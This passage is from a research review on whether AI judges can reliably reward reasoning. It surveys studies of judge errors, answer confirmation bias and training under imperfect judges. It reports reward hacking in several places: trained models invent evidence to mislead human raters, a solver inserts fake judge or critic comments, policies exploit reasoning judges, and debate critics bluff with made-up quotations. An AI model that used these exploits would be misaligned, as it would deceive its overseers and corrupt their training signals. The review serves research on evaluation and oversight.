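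Causal importance could also be more useful as a test than as a reward. At intervals during training, a developer can cut traces short and see whether the model's answers still depend on them, without using the result to update the weights. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar use of monitorability, which the company evaluates during training and before deployment. If causal importance falls, the developer can change the tasks or add demonstrations. Demonstrations shape the trace too, so the objection still partly applies, but a model that imitates a few dozen of them at the start is under less pressure than one rewarded for every trace it writes.

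## Whether judges can tell if reasoning supports its conclusion

A sufficiency reward works only if the judge can distinguish reasoning that supports its conclusion from reasoning that only appears to. Researchers test this on arguments whose quality they already know, often because they inserted the flaws themselves. The same judges would probably do worse when providing the reward, because the model would then be trained to produce reasoning they approve of, and the test arguments were not produced that way.

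### Broken and missing steps

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) started with 450 solutions to competition mathematics problems. Human labellers had approved every step, and half of the solutions had 13 steps or more. A language model then rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it still sounded plausible but no longer followed, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x".

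Three judges took two tests. In the single-step test, the judge read the solution up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed. In the whole-solution test, it read the full solution and had to name the faulty step, if there was one. The judges also took both tests on the original solutions, to give a count of false alarms.

| Judge | Single step: fault detected | Single step: false alarms | Whole solution: fault detected | Whole solution: right step named | Whole solution: false alarms |
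|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

The false alarms on whole solutions are a serious problem for training. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 traces contain a broken step. A judge with o4-mini's rates would flag 94 of those, but also 364 of the 900 sound traces, so only about one flag in five would be correct. Some false alarms may be real errors that the human labellers missed, but the labellers would have to have missed a great many to explain rates of 40% to 55%.

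When the judges named the wrong step, they tended to pick one earlier than the faulty step, perhaps because they stopped at the first step that looked suspicious. In the single-step test, o4-mini caught faults more often in steps full of mathematical symbols than in steps written mostly in words. This suggests that judges would do worse on medical or policy arguments, which contain few symbols.

The judges often missed different faults. Mittal and Arike estimate that several judges together could detect more than 98% of the altered steps. But rejecting a trace whenever any one judge flagged it would also increase false alarms.

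The researchers also deleted between 10% and 70% of the steps in the middle of each solution and asked the judges to rate its completeness from 0 to 4. The average ratings were between 3.8 and 3.9 with 10% deleted, and still between 2.9 and 3.3 with 70% deleted. GPT-4.1 provided reference ratings after being shown the deleted steps, and these fell further, from 3.5 to 2.2. The reference ratings are questionable because GPT-4.1 was also one of the judges. But the judges' own average ratings fell by less than one point even when most of the middle of a solution was missing. A judge that can do the mathematics may fill in the missing steps itself without noticing that the solution omitted them.

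### Steps that look important

A judge might also be able to tell from the text which steps led the model to its answer. To find out, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, first measured each step's effect by resampling. They stopped a trace after every step, let the model finish it 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. If V(s) is the chance of reaching that answer from the text so far, s, then the effect of the next step, a, is

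A(s, a) = V(s followed by a) − V(s)

They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. This remark had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer. Later, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%. The two remarks read similarly, but only the second led the model to find a real mistake, a wrong sign.

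Most of the tests used traces that Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, wrote for mathematics questions. About 2% of the steps were consequential. The researchers asked four Qwen models, the largest with 32 billion weights, to rate how much each step had mattered. They scored the ratings by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the consequential steps rank near the top. Guessing would score about 0.02.

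A perfect score of 1 was impossible because the measured effects were estimates from random samples. To find a realistic maximum, the researchers tested how well the results from half of the samples predicted which steps were consequential in the other half. The best untrained judge scored a ninth of this maximum on questions from the main benchmarks and a sixth on questions from another competition.

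Training the judges on the measured effects helped, but they scored much better on traces that ended in a wrong answer (0.28 to 0.30, about half the maximum) than on traces that ended in a right one (0.065 to 0.10, against a maximum of 0.51 to 0.64). Du and colleagues warn that the better result may partly reflect a shortcut. Small models often produce a wrong answer suddenly at the end, so a judge can do well by picking the step that states it. Larger judges did little better than small ones after this training, which suggests that the text contains little of the information they needed.

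A step can be essential to an argument without being consequential in this sense. If a model would have calculated a subtotal correctly on almost every attempt, writing it down barely changes how likely the model is to reach its final answer, even though the answer depends on the subtotal. A judge that correctly calls this step important to the argument would still be wrong by the researchers' measure. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether judges can recognise good support, but stronger evidence that a judge's opinion of a trace reveals little about how the model reached its answer.

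The same measure can detect reasoning that probably made no difference to the model's answer. The researchers gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 moral dilemmas in its longer reasoning mode. When the prompt didn't suggest an answer, 58% of the model's traces contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt did suggest one, the model agreed with it 95% of the time, and only 15% of its traces contained a consequential step.

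### When the reasoning sways the verdict on the answer

Reading the reasoning behind an answer gives a judge more information, but it can also mislead the judge. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) compares judges' verdicts on whether answers were correct, with and without the reasoning. One test used 500 factual questions that people had typed into a search engine. Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% of them correctly and DeepSeek-V3.1 46.4%. The table shows how often each judge's verdict was right.

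| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers alone | With reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers alone | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% | 33.2% | 75.8% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 74.0% | 88.0% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% | 76.2% | 80.4% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 84.0% | 90.0% | 55.8% |

Qwen3-8B's reasoning misled the weakest judge, raising the share of answers it accepted from 57.8% to 88.0%. Howe and Carroll's small judge similarly approved violations after reading the trace. Qwen3-8B's reasoning helped two of the stronger judges find errors, but it also made Claude Sonnet 4.5 too strict, and that judge rejected about 44% of the correct answers.

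DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled every judge, including DeepSeek-V3.1 itself. The share of answers GPT-4o accepted rose from 52.8% to 91.6%. Tu and colleagues suspect that these traces are so plausible and well organised that they hide the errors. The judges had to give a verdict without reasoning first, and might have been misled less often if they had been able to check the facts. Evidently, a strong judge that does well with a weak model's reasoning can still be misled by a stronger model's.

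The researchers then inserted four irrelevant sentences, such as a remark that the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days, into Qwen3-8B's traces. Of the model's answers, 44.8% were correct. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of the answers with the original traces, 39.2% with the irrelevant sentences at the end and 18.4% with them at the start. When the researchers made the opening sentences false, it accepted slightly more, 23.4%. DeepSeek-V3.1's acceptance rate fell from 24.4% to 1.0% with irrelevant sentences at the start. An odd opening is a fair reason to trust a trace a little less, but 1.0% is far too low when nearly half the answers are correct. The judges seem to have reacted more to how smoothly the text read than to whether it was true.

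The UK AI Security Institute found a similar effect in monitoring, where adding a model's full reasoning to a log of its actions made a monitor miss more violations.

### When the answer sways the verdict on the reasoning

A right answer can also influence how judges assess the reasoning behind it. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested whether judges can find bad reasoning in a mathematics solution when its answer is right. They damaged correct solutions by shuffling the steps, removing an essential step, or deleting from the question a fact that the solution relied on. For a fourth type of fault, they had a model write circular arguments for the right answer. The judges graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the fault.

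Every model could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. The models also recognised at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and rejected at least 97.4% of the solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. They did much worse when only the reasoning was wrong. In the first version of the paper, Sun and colleagues reported a lowest score of 47.9%, for GPT 5.4. The current version covers nine models. OpenAI's o1, the oldest, scored lowest at 25.2%, GPT-5 scored 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 83.4%.

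One circular solution was for a problem about a collector with 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution cited an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and concluded that there must be 20 trucks, because 20 is the number that makes 60 when added to its double. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. According to a summary of the model's reasoning, it credited the solution with the idea behind the equation t + 2t = 60, though the equation did not appear there, and treated the jargon as harmless.

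There is some case for this grade, since the solution does check that 20 fits. Some of the other failures also depend partly on the standard used for grading. GPT 5.4 identified that one solution's steps were out of order but did not count this as a real logical flaw, and some teachers would agree. But the instructions said that such solutions should lose marks, so the models at least failed to apply the standard they were given.

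People did better than the models, but on easier problems. In the study, 195 adults solved grade-school problems and graded solutions to them. They solved 80.8% correctly and noticed 74.5% of the faults in solutions with right answers, though they were close to chance when a step was missing. The human and model figures are not directly comparable, because the models' scores also cover harder problems, on which the models did worse.

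The judges often solved the problem themselves and then checked whether the answers matched. Sun and colleagues call the resulting tendency answer confirmation bias. To test whether the answer influenced the verdict, they took flawed solutions that four open-weight models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer. Between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts changed. They got similar results when they left the text unchanged and replaced only the models' internal activity at the answer with their activity for the wrong answer.

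These changes show that the verdict depends on the answer, but a solution with a wrong answer should lose marks anyway. A judge could reject the altered solution for its answer without noticing the flaw in its reasoning.

The researchers also trained a probe to detect valid reasoning from a judge's activations. It was about 89% accurate on new cases where the judge's verdict was right, but worse than chance on flawed solutions that had fooled the judge. They conclude that a right answer can corrupt the judge's internal representation of whether the reasoning is valid. But the probe was trained only on cases where the verdict was right, so it may have learned to predict the verdict rather than the validity of the reasoning. A second probe, also trained on cases where the judge had been fooled, was still close to chance on such cases. This is better evidence that the judge's activations did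 not encode the flaw in a form that a simple probe could detect.

### What hiding the answer would change

If seeing the stated answer biases the judge, a natural remedy is to hide it, as is already done for evidence-only judges. Hiding the answer would stop the judge from approving a solution just because the last line matches its own result. But the judge can still work out the answer from the question and then read the reasoning with that answer in mind. Sun and colleagues replaced right answers with wrong ones, so they did not test how much hiding the answers would help.

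Answer leakage is also a problem. Deleting every "20" from the truck solution would still leave the statement that the number of trucks plus its double is 60. The judge could work out the answer from that, so this circular argument would get full marks if the reward depended on the judge reaching the answer.

Developers could instead reward only the improvement that the reasoning makes. If x is the question, z the reasoning and y the right answer, the reward would be

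p(y | x, z) − p(y | x)

where p is the probability that the judge gives to the right answer. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Question | Reasoning | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the judge | Sound | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Easy for the judge | Circular | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Hard for the judge | Sound | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Hard for the judge | Circular | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

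On easy questions, the circular argument earns no reward, and the sound one earns almost none. The reward is informative only on questions that the judge cannot answer alone, which is one reason Liu, Leng and colleagues favoured questions that required the picture. But the judge is also least able to check the reasoning on those questions. In practice, a circular argument that sounded authoritative might also raise the probability that the judge gives the answer, just as DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning made judges accept wrong answers.

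### Judges that rationalise their own verdicts

A judge usually explains its verdict, and its explanation can be a post-hoc rationalisation too. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, test for this by changing information that should not matter, such as a label naming the source of a text. Let X be the texts being compared, C the labels, r the judge's ranking, e its explanation and φ(e) any measurable property of that explanation. A judge is cue-invariant if

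P(r | X, C) = P(r | X) and E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

Changing the labels but not the texts should not change the verdict or, on average, the explanation. The researchers treat this as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. A judge could ignore the labels and still give reasons that had nothing to do with its choice.

The researchers tested five open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, the judge compared two summaries of a document that were paraphrases of each other, so the right verdict was a tie. The labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older summarising software. The researchers showed the labels correctly, swapped them, replaced them with an uninformative badge, or hid them. In another condition, the judge gave a verdict with the labels swapped and then saw the correct ones.

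They compared three ways of judging. The simplest asked for a verdict and a short explanation. Another asked the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The third, Proof-Before-Preference, fixes the evidence before the judge states any preference:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary under the same four criteria, quoting the passages that support them, and gives no verdict.
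2. The notes are then locked, and the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
3. The scores determine the ranking, and the judge's explanation may refer only to the notes.

The table gives the range across the five judges. The last column shows how far the judges' choices shifted towards one summary when the researchers padded it with repetition.

| Method | Recognised a tie with labels hidden | Changed verdict when labels were corrected | Shift towards padded summary |
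|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | about 0% | 76–85% | 4–11 points |
| Criteria first | 71–84% | 76–82% | 9–14 points |
| Evidence locked first | 82–94% | 5–22% | 0–2 points |

Judges were more vulnerable to padding when asked for criteria without locking their evidence than when asked for a direct verdict. The criteria may have given them more points on which to praise the longer text. When judges used criteria alone, 48% to 70% of their explanations echoed the padding as a merit, compared with 15% to 26% when they had locked their evidence.

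Part of the improvement after the labels were corrected follows from the design, because a judge that cannot revise its notes has little room to revise its verdict. The direct-verdict results are also puzzling, because those judges barely moved towards the labels when the labels were swapped, yet most changed their verdicts when the labels were corrected. Some may have changed only because they had to judge again. Asking them to judge a second time with unchanged labels could test this.

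The measurements of the explanations are less convincing. Tapwal and colleagues turned each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the distance between lists on a scale from 0 to 1. When the labels changed but the verdict did not, the average distance was 0.75 to 0.81. A distance above 0.5 means that the lists point in broadly opposite directions, which is odd for two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts. They present these figures as diagnostics for relative comparison, and they report no confidence intervals for any of their results.

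Locking the evidence also doesn't ensure that it is fair. The published prompt gives the judge the labels while it writes its notes, so they could bias its choice of quotations towards one summary, and locking would preserve that bias. Hiding the labels until the notes are complete would be safer. Even fair notes don't guarantee a fair verdict, since the judges in *Cherry-pick Override* often listed the contrary evidence and then disregarded it.

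### Replacing the verdict with a prediction

If judges' opinions are unreliable, it may be better to score responses without them. One group of researchers tried scoring a response by how much it improved an outside model's predictions of relevant facts, such as the results of web searches. They compared the model's predictions when it read only the question with its predictions when it also read the response. A vague or evasive response should not improve the predictions, even if it reads well.

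The attempt failed. Different predictor models rarely agreed on which responses were useful, and the scores did not correlate with the models' ratings on LMArena. The researchers suspect that overlaps in wording had a much larger effect on the scores than content did. A response that shares words with a search result makes that result easier to predict, even if the response adds no understanding.

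The disagreement between predictors is the more damaging result. LMArena ratings reflect what people prefer, so a good measure of informativeness might not track them closely. But if a response's score depends mostly on which predictor is used, it doesn't measure a property of the response. Viteri and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty because their model had to predict a short, known answer instead of loosely related text from the web.

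### A judge trained on expert ratings

There is some evidence that training can improve judges, even on questions where no program can check the answer. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment on critiques of arguments in areas such as philosophy, decision theory and AI safety strategy. The researchers had expert ratings of these critiques but few written explanations for them, so they trained a judge, Qwen 3.6-27B, to rate critiques without writing any reasoning.

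The judge assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9, and its rating is the average

Σ_d d · p(d)

Training on this average alone would let a judge match an expert rating of 4.5, for example, by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9. The researchers instead trained it to spread its probability in a bell shape around the expert's rating, so that small errors were penalised less than large ones.

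They measured how often the judge ranked pairs of critiques differently from the expert, weighting some pairs more than others. Training closed about half of the gap between the original judge and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, on critiques the judge had not seen. Training helped on all five splits of the data into training and test sets. On one split, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076, and longer training reduced it to 0.053.

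Most of the gain came from recognising bad critiques. One test set contained 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated at or near the bottom of the scale. The untrained judge gave 29% of them at least 0.9 out of 1, compared with 10% of 42 equally poor critiques written by people. The trained judge rated none in either group that highly. The untrained judge may have overrated the model-written critiques because of their fluent style. But the researchers had used other judge models to select those critiques, which favoured ones that judges tend to overrate.

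The trained judge still outperformed the original judge on reworded critiques, which suggests that it had not only learned to distrust a particular style. After the standard training, it did worse than the original on Mandarin translations in two of the five divisions. In the one division where the researchers trained it for longer, its error on translations fell almost to the level in English. Superficial features that survive both rewording and translation could still explain some of the improvement.

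A judge trained this way learns the standards of whoever supplied the ratings, including any blind spots. The researchers hoped to use the judge to provide rewards, but had not yet trained a model against it. They expected such a model to find ways to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

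## What models learn when the judge can be fooled

Training strengthens whichever arguments the judge accepts, so a reasoner can learn mainly to exploit a mistake that lowers the judge's benchmark score by only a point or two.

### Small errors under selection

Suppose a judge gives a reward of 1 when it accepts the evidence for an answer and 0 when it rejects it. The judge accepts 90% of sound evidence and 60% of rationalised evidence, which is gathered to defend an answer but does not really support it. On average, sound evidence earns 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 more than rationalised evidence.

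That gap is enough to teach the reasoner to prefer sound evidence, provided the judge's error rates never change. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show this for a common type of reinforcement learning. Let p be the share of bad attempts, and let J be the judge's acceptance rate for good attempts minus its rate for bad ones. Then

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so bad attempts die out whenever J is above zero, and a small J only makes this slower. The researchers trained a small model to write Python programs with artificially corrupted rewards. Its accuracy rose when J was above zero and fell when J was below it.

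However, Rad and colleagues note that error rates may drift during training, and that AI judges can have systematic biases as well as random errors. In the example, the 60% could be an average over very different kinds of evidence. Suppose one rationalised attempt in twenty uses a device that the judge always accepts, and the judge accepts the other nineteen about 58% of the time, so the average is still 60%. The table shows a simplified form of training that starts with half of the attempts sound. Each round multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by the judge's acceptance rate for that kind, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

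| Round | Sound | Ordinary rationalisation | Rationalisation with the device | Judge accepts of all rationalised attempts | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 60% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 84% | 9% | 7% | 77% | 0.88 |
| 10 | 87% | 1% | 12% | 97% | 0.91 |
| 20 | 71% | 0% | 29% | 100% | 0.93 |
| 30 | 46% | 0% | 54% | 100% | 0.95 |
| 50 | 9% | 0% | 91% | 100% | 0.99 |

For about eight rounds, training works as expected from the average gap. By then, most of the remaining rationalisations use the device, J has fallen below zero, and the share of sound evidence starts to fall. The reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would not notice the problem. A benchmark of 100 rationalised arguments would have contained about five with the device, and the judge's errors on those five would have looked like its other errors.

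Training also gives the reasoner many chances to find such a device. If one rationalised attempt in twenty passes, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts passes is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 5% for a single attempt, 56% for 16 and about 96% for 64. Attempts by the same model tend to resemble one another, so the real chance on one question may be lower, but training covers thousands of questions. Many algorithms also standardise the rewards within each batch, as Viteri and colleagues did. If one attempt in 64 passes, its standardised reward is about 7.9, while each failure gets about −0.13. On a question that the reasoner cannot answer properly, the only attempt that training strengthens may be the one that fooled the judge.

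Wrongly rejecting sound evidence is a less dangerous mistake because the reasoner cannot exploit it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) associates this mistake with programs that compare answers by fixed rules, and associates the opposite mistake, accepting bad solutions, with language model judges. But wrong rejections still matter, since the device in the example did better than sound evidence only because the judge rejected one sound attempt in ten. If the judge had accepted them all, the device could at best have matched sound evidence.

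### A judge that never saw the story

The best-known experiment on models that learn to fool their evaluators used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and use its predictions as the reward. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) applied this method to QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. They trained it with two different rewards, one based on people's ratings of arguments for this task and one based on general preferences between chatbot replies. In a separate experiment, they rewarded another model for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests.

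They then asked people to judge the outputs. The people checking answers had the passage and three minutes, and those checking programs had ten minutes and could run the code. Training barely improved correctness, but people approved the outputs more often. The last two columns show how often people accepted a wrong output, using only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

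| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model invented evidence both before and after training, but its inventions became more convincing. In one case, it made up economic statistics about open-access journals, and an evaluator accepted the wrong answer because of them. It also became less likely to contradict itself when defending a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues concluded that ordinary training could teach a model to mislead people even if no one intended that.

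In a 2026 critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that the training was ordinary. They inspected the code and found that the reward model had received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

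The model in training had hardly more information, because the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens. When the critics asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, it judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. In their replication, the trained models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. A model in this position can still learn to write better arguments even though it cannot learn to answer correctly.

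The critics repeated the reading experiment with the general reward. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but shortened the story and hid it from the reward model again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the story.

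That last test also weakens the critics' claim that the missing text alone caused the original reward hacking. With the text missing again but the newer model in place, rising reward and falling accuracy no longer occurred together. The older model or its prompt must have contributed to the original result.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the training on ratings of arguments or the full programming experiment, although they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. According to them, the original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often cannot check everything. Chandna and colleagues answer that the original paper never mentions this choice. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but think the experiment greatly exaggerates how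 much standard RLHF leads models to do so.

The human measurements are still valid. People who had the story accepted more wrong answers after this training, but the cause is disputed. For judges without access to the source, a narrower claim than the original is fairly secure. A judge that sees only an argument cannot tell a real quotation from an invented one, so J is close to zero for that difference. J may even be negative, because a model can tailor an invented quotation to fit its answer.

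Hiding the source can still work if another part of the reward depends on the truth, as it did with Liu, Leng and colleagues' blind reader. The reward model in the QuALITY experiment had no such check. When the critics hid the story again, the newer model learned almost nothing from the reward model's scores about which answers were right.

### Judges that reason before they score

Another way to improve a judge is to let it reason before it gives a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps in training in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference judge, a large open-weight model called gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 responses to ordinary requests on a scale of 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to give the same scores. Some learned to give a score immediately, while others learned to imitate the reference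 judge's written reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded them for matching its scores.

Each small judge then provided the reward for training other models, including Llama 3.1 8B, for up to 1,200 steps. The researchers had the reference judge score the trained models' responses to 1,000 new requests. In the table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

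| Small judge | Agreement with reference judge | Reference judge's scores for models trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given scoring guides | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 86.0 | Stayed low despite high rewards |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Became very high |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Became very high |

The agreement scores would not have predicted these results. The 14B judge with scoring guides agreed most closely with the reference judge, but models trained on it still learned to raise its scores while their reference scores fell. Some of the highest reference scores came from models trained on the 4B reasoning judge, which had the lowest agreement in the table. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the decline in reference scores but did not prevent it.

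The reasoning judges could also be fooled. Liu, Yu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from the Llama model trained on the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned to exploit the judge systematically instead of doing what users asked. The same method worked on the reference judge, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to guard against it, so the reference scores no longer measured quality.

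The method also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, in a different kind of test. The Arena-Hard benchmark has a judge compare a model's responses with those of a fixed competitor. The small Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing but only 39.1% on difficult requests. OpenAI's o3, a far more capable model, scored 92.4% and 86.8%. Another version of the Llama model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 86.2% on the difficult requests.

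Perez and colleagues took transfer to other judges as a sign that their evidence did not depend on one judge's quirks. Here, three different judge models rewarded responses that would have been useless to a person, so agreement between models is weak evidence that a response is good. Hiding the stated conclusion from the judge would probably not help either, because the exploit was in the text the judge had to read.

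Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone led to the same reward hacking as judges that did not reason. Judges trained to imitate very short reasoning, about 43 tokens on average, did worse than those trained to imitate longer reasoning. A plausible explanation is that imitating the reference judge in detail gave the small judges some of its weaknesses, so a model that learned to fool them would also have learned to fool the reference judge.

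### Adding a critic

An opponent that looks for flaws in each solution could also help the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training in which a model supplies the reward. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge with fixed weights. All the problems had known correct answers, which the researchers used only for measurement.

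In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was right. In debate training, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and argued against it before the judge decided. The solver's reward was its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic's was the remaining share, apart from penalties for bad formatting or excessive length. Both roles could reason privately first, and the judge saw only what they chose to present.

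The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. With the judge alone, the solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the difference. The researchers consider the stability more important than the extra two points, since a developer without correct answers would not know when to stop training.

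The baseline followed much the same course as the worked example. The solver learned to insert comments written to look like they came from the judge or a critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the solver did not develop these habits, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

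The comparison does not completely isolate the critic's effect. To keep debate training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The solver therefore had less opportunity to find exploits in a given number of steps, which might account for some of the stability but less obviously explains the higher peak.

A second experiment also suggests that the exchange itself helps. The researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. Its verdicts deteriorated fastest with no critic, more slowly with one, and most slowly when the solver could also reply to the criticism. With the reply, the solver was almost as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and a critic. The researchers had found no benefit from allowing a reply when they used the stronger judge, whose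 verdicts were already holding up.

### When the critic fools the judge

The critic has the same incentive as Yudkowsky's clever arguer, because its reward depends on the judge rejecting the solution, whether or not the solution is wrong. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, because conceding brought little reward.

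In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every exchange. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy collapsed in these runs. Limiting the critic to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues believe that, with current models, debate training will teach the critic to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

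Even with the limit, the critic sometimes relied on bold type, capital letters and quibbles about the problem's wording. Against the weakened judge, it mostly bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that some of this is acceptable because developers would keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critic after training. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer. But if a bluff succeeds against a sound solution, the solver loses reward for good work, so the critic's dishonesty also affects the solver's training.

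The researchers also tried rewarding the critic for leading the judge to the truth, using correct answers and a fixed set of solutions. The critic could learn to recognise which solutions were right, but it learned only slowly to convince the judge. A judge may fail to recognise a correct criticism, so better critics will not remove all of its errors.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, reached a compatible conclusion from debates without training. They found that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and when the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. A critic trained to bluff could easily fool a judge that accepts its claims without checking them.

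Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment, also from 2026, with less favourable results. Wells and colleagues found that training made the solver more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out one difference, which is that Wells and colleagues used easier problems that their model could mostly solve before training.

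Mathematics also suits debate because a critic can point to a specific false step. On questions of judgement, a judge may find it harder to tell a good objection from a persuasive one, and nobody has shown that the benefit extends to such questions.

### Training the judge as well

DeepMind's experiment did not train the judge on its mistakes, but an earlier method from OpenAI trained both the judge and the reasoner. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls the judge a verifier and the reasoner a prover. The method aims to make solutions legible, meaning that a reader can easily check whether they are right.

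A verifier can check solutions reliably when two conditions hold. It accepts a helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness), and no equally capable prover can make it accept an incorrect one (soundness). Ordinary judge benchmarks measure something like completeness but only a weak form of soundness, because their wrong solutions do not come from a prover trained to fool that judge.

The training used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers and proceeded in rounds:

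1. The researchers trained a small verifier to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They trained a much larger prover against that verifier. Its prompt told it to be either helpful, writing correct solutions, or "sneaky", writing incorrect ones that would pass as correct.
3. They added the prover's new solutions to the mix and trained a fresh verifier.

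Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for its batch. In the version that worked best, the prover's reward was

- V′, if V′ is above zero and the solution suits the role
- −V′, if V′ is above zero and the solution does not suit the role
- −1, if V′ is zero or below

The sneaky prover therefore received the most reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Such solutions became dominant in the worked example, but here the next verifier trained on them.

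As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover generally needed more training to find a convincing wrong solution. Larger verifiers became robust sooner. When the researchers trained separate attackers, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood them from the second round on, within the 8,000-step limit. One with a thousandth was vulnerable to some attacks until the fifth. A much smaller verifier made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust. The researchers suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

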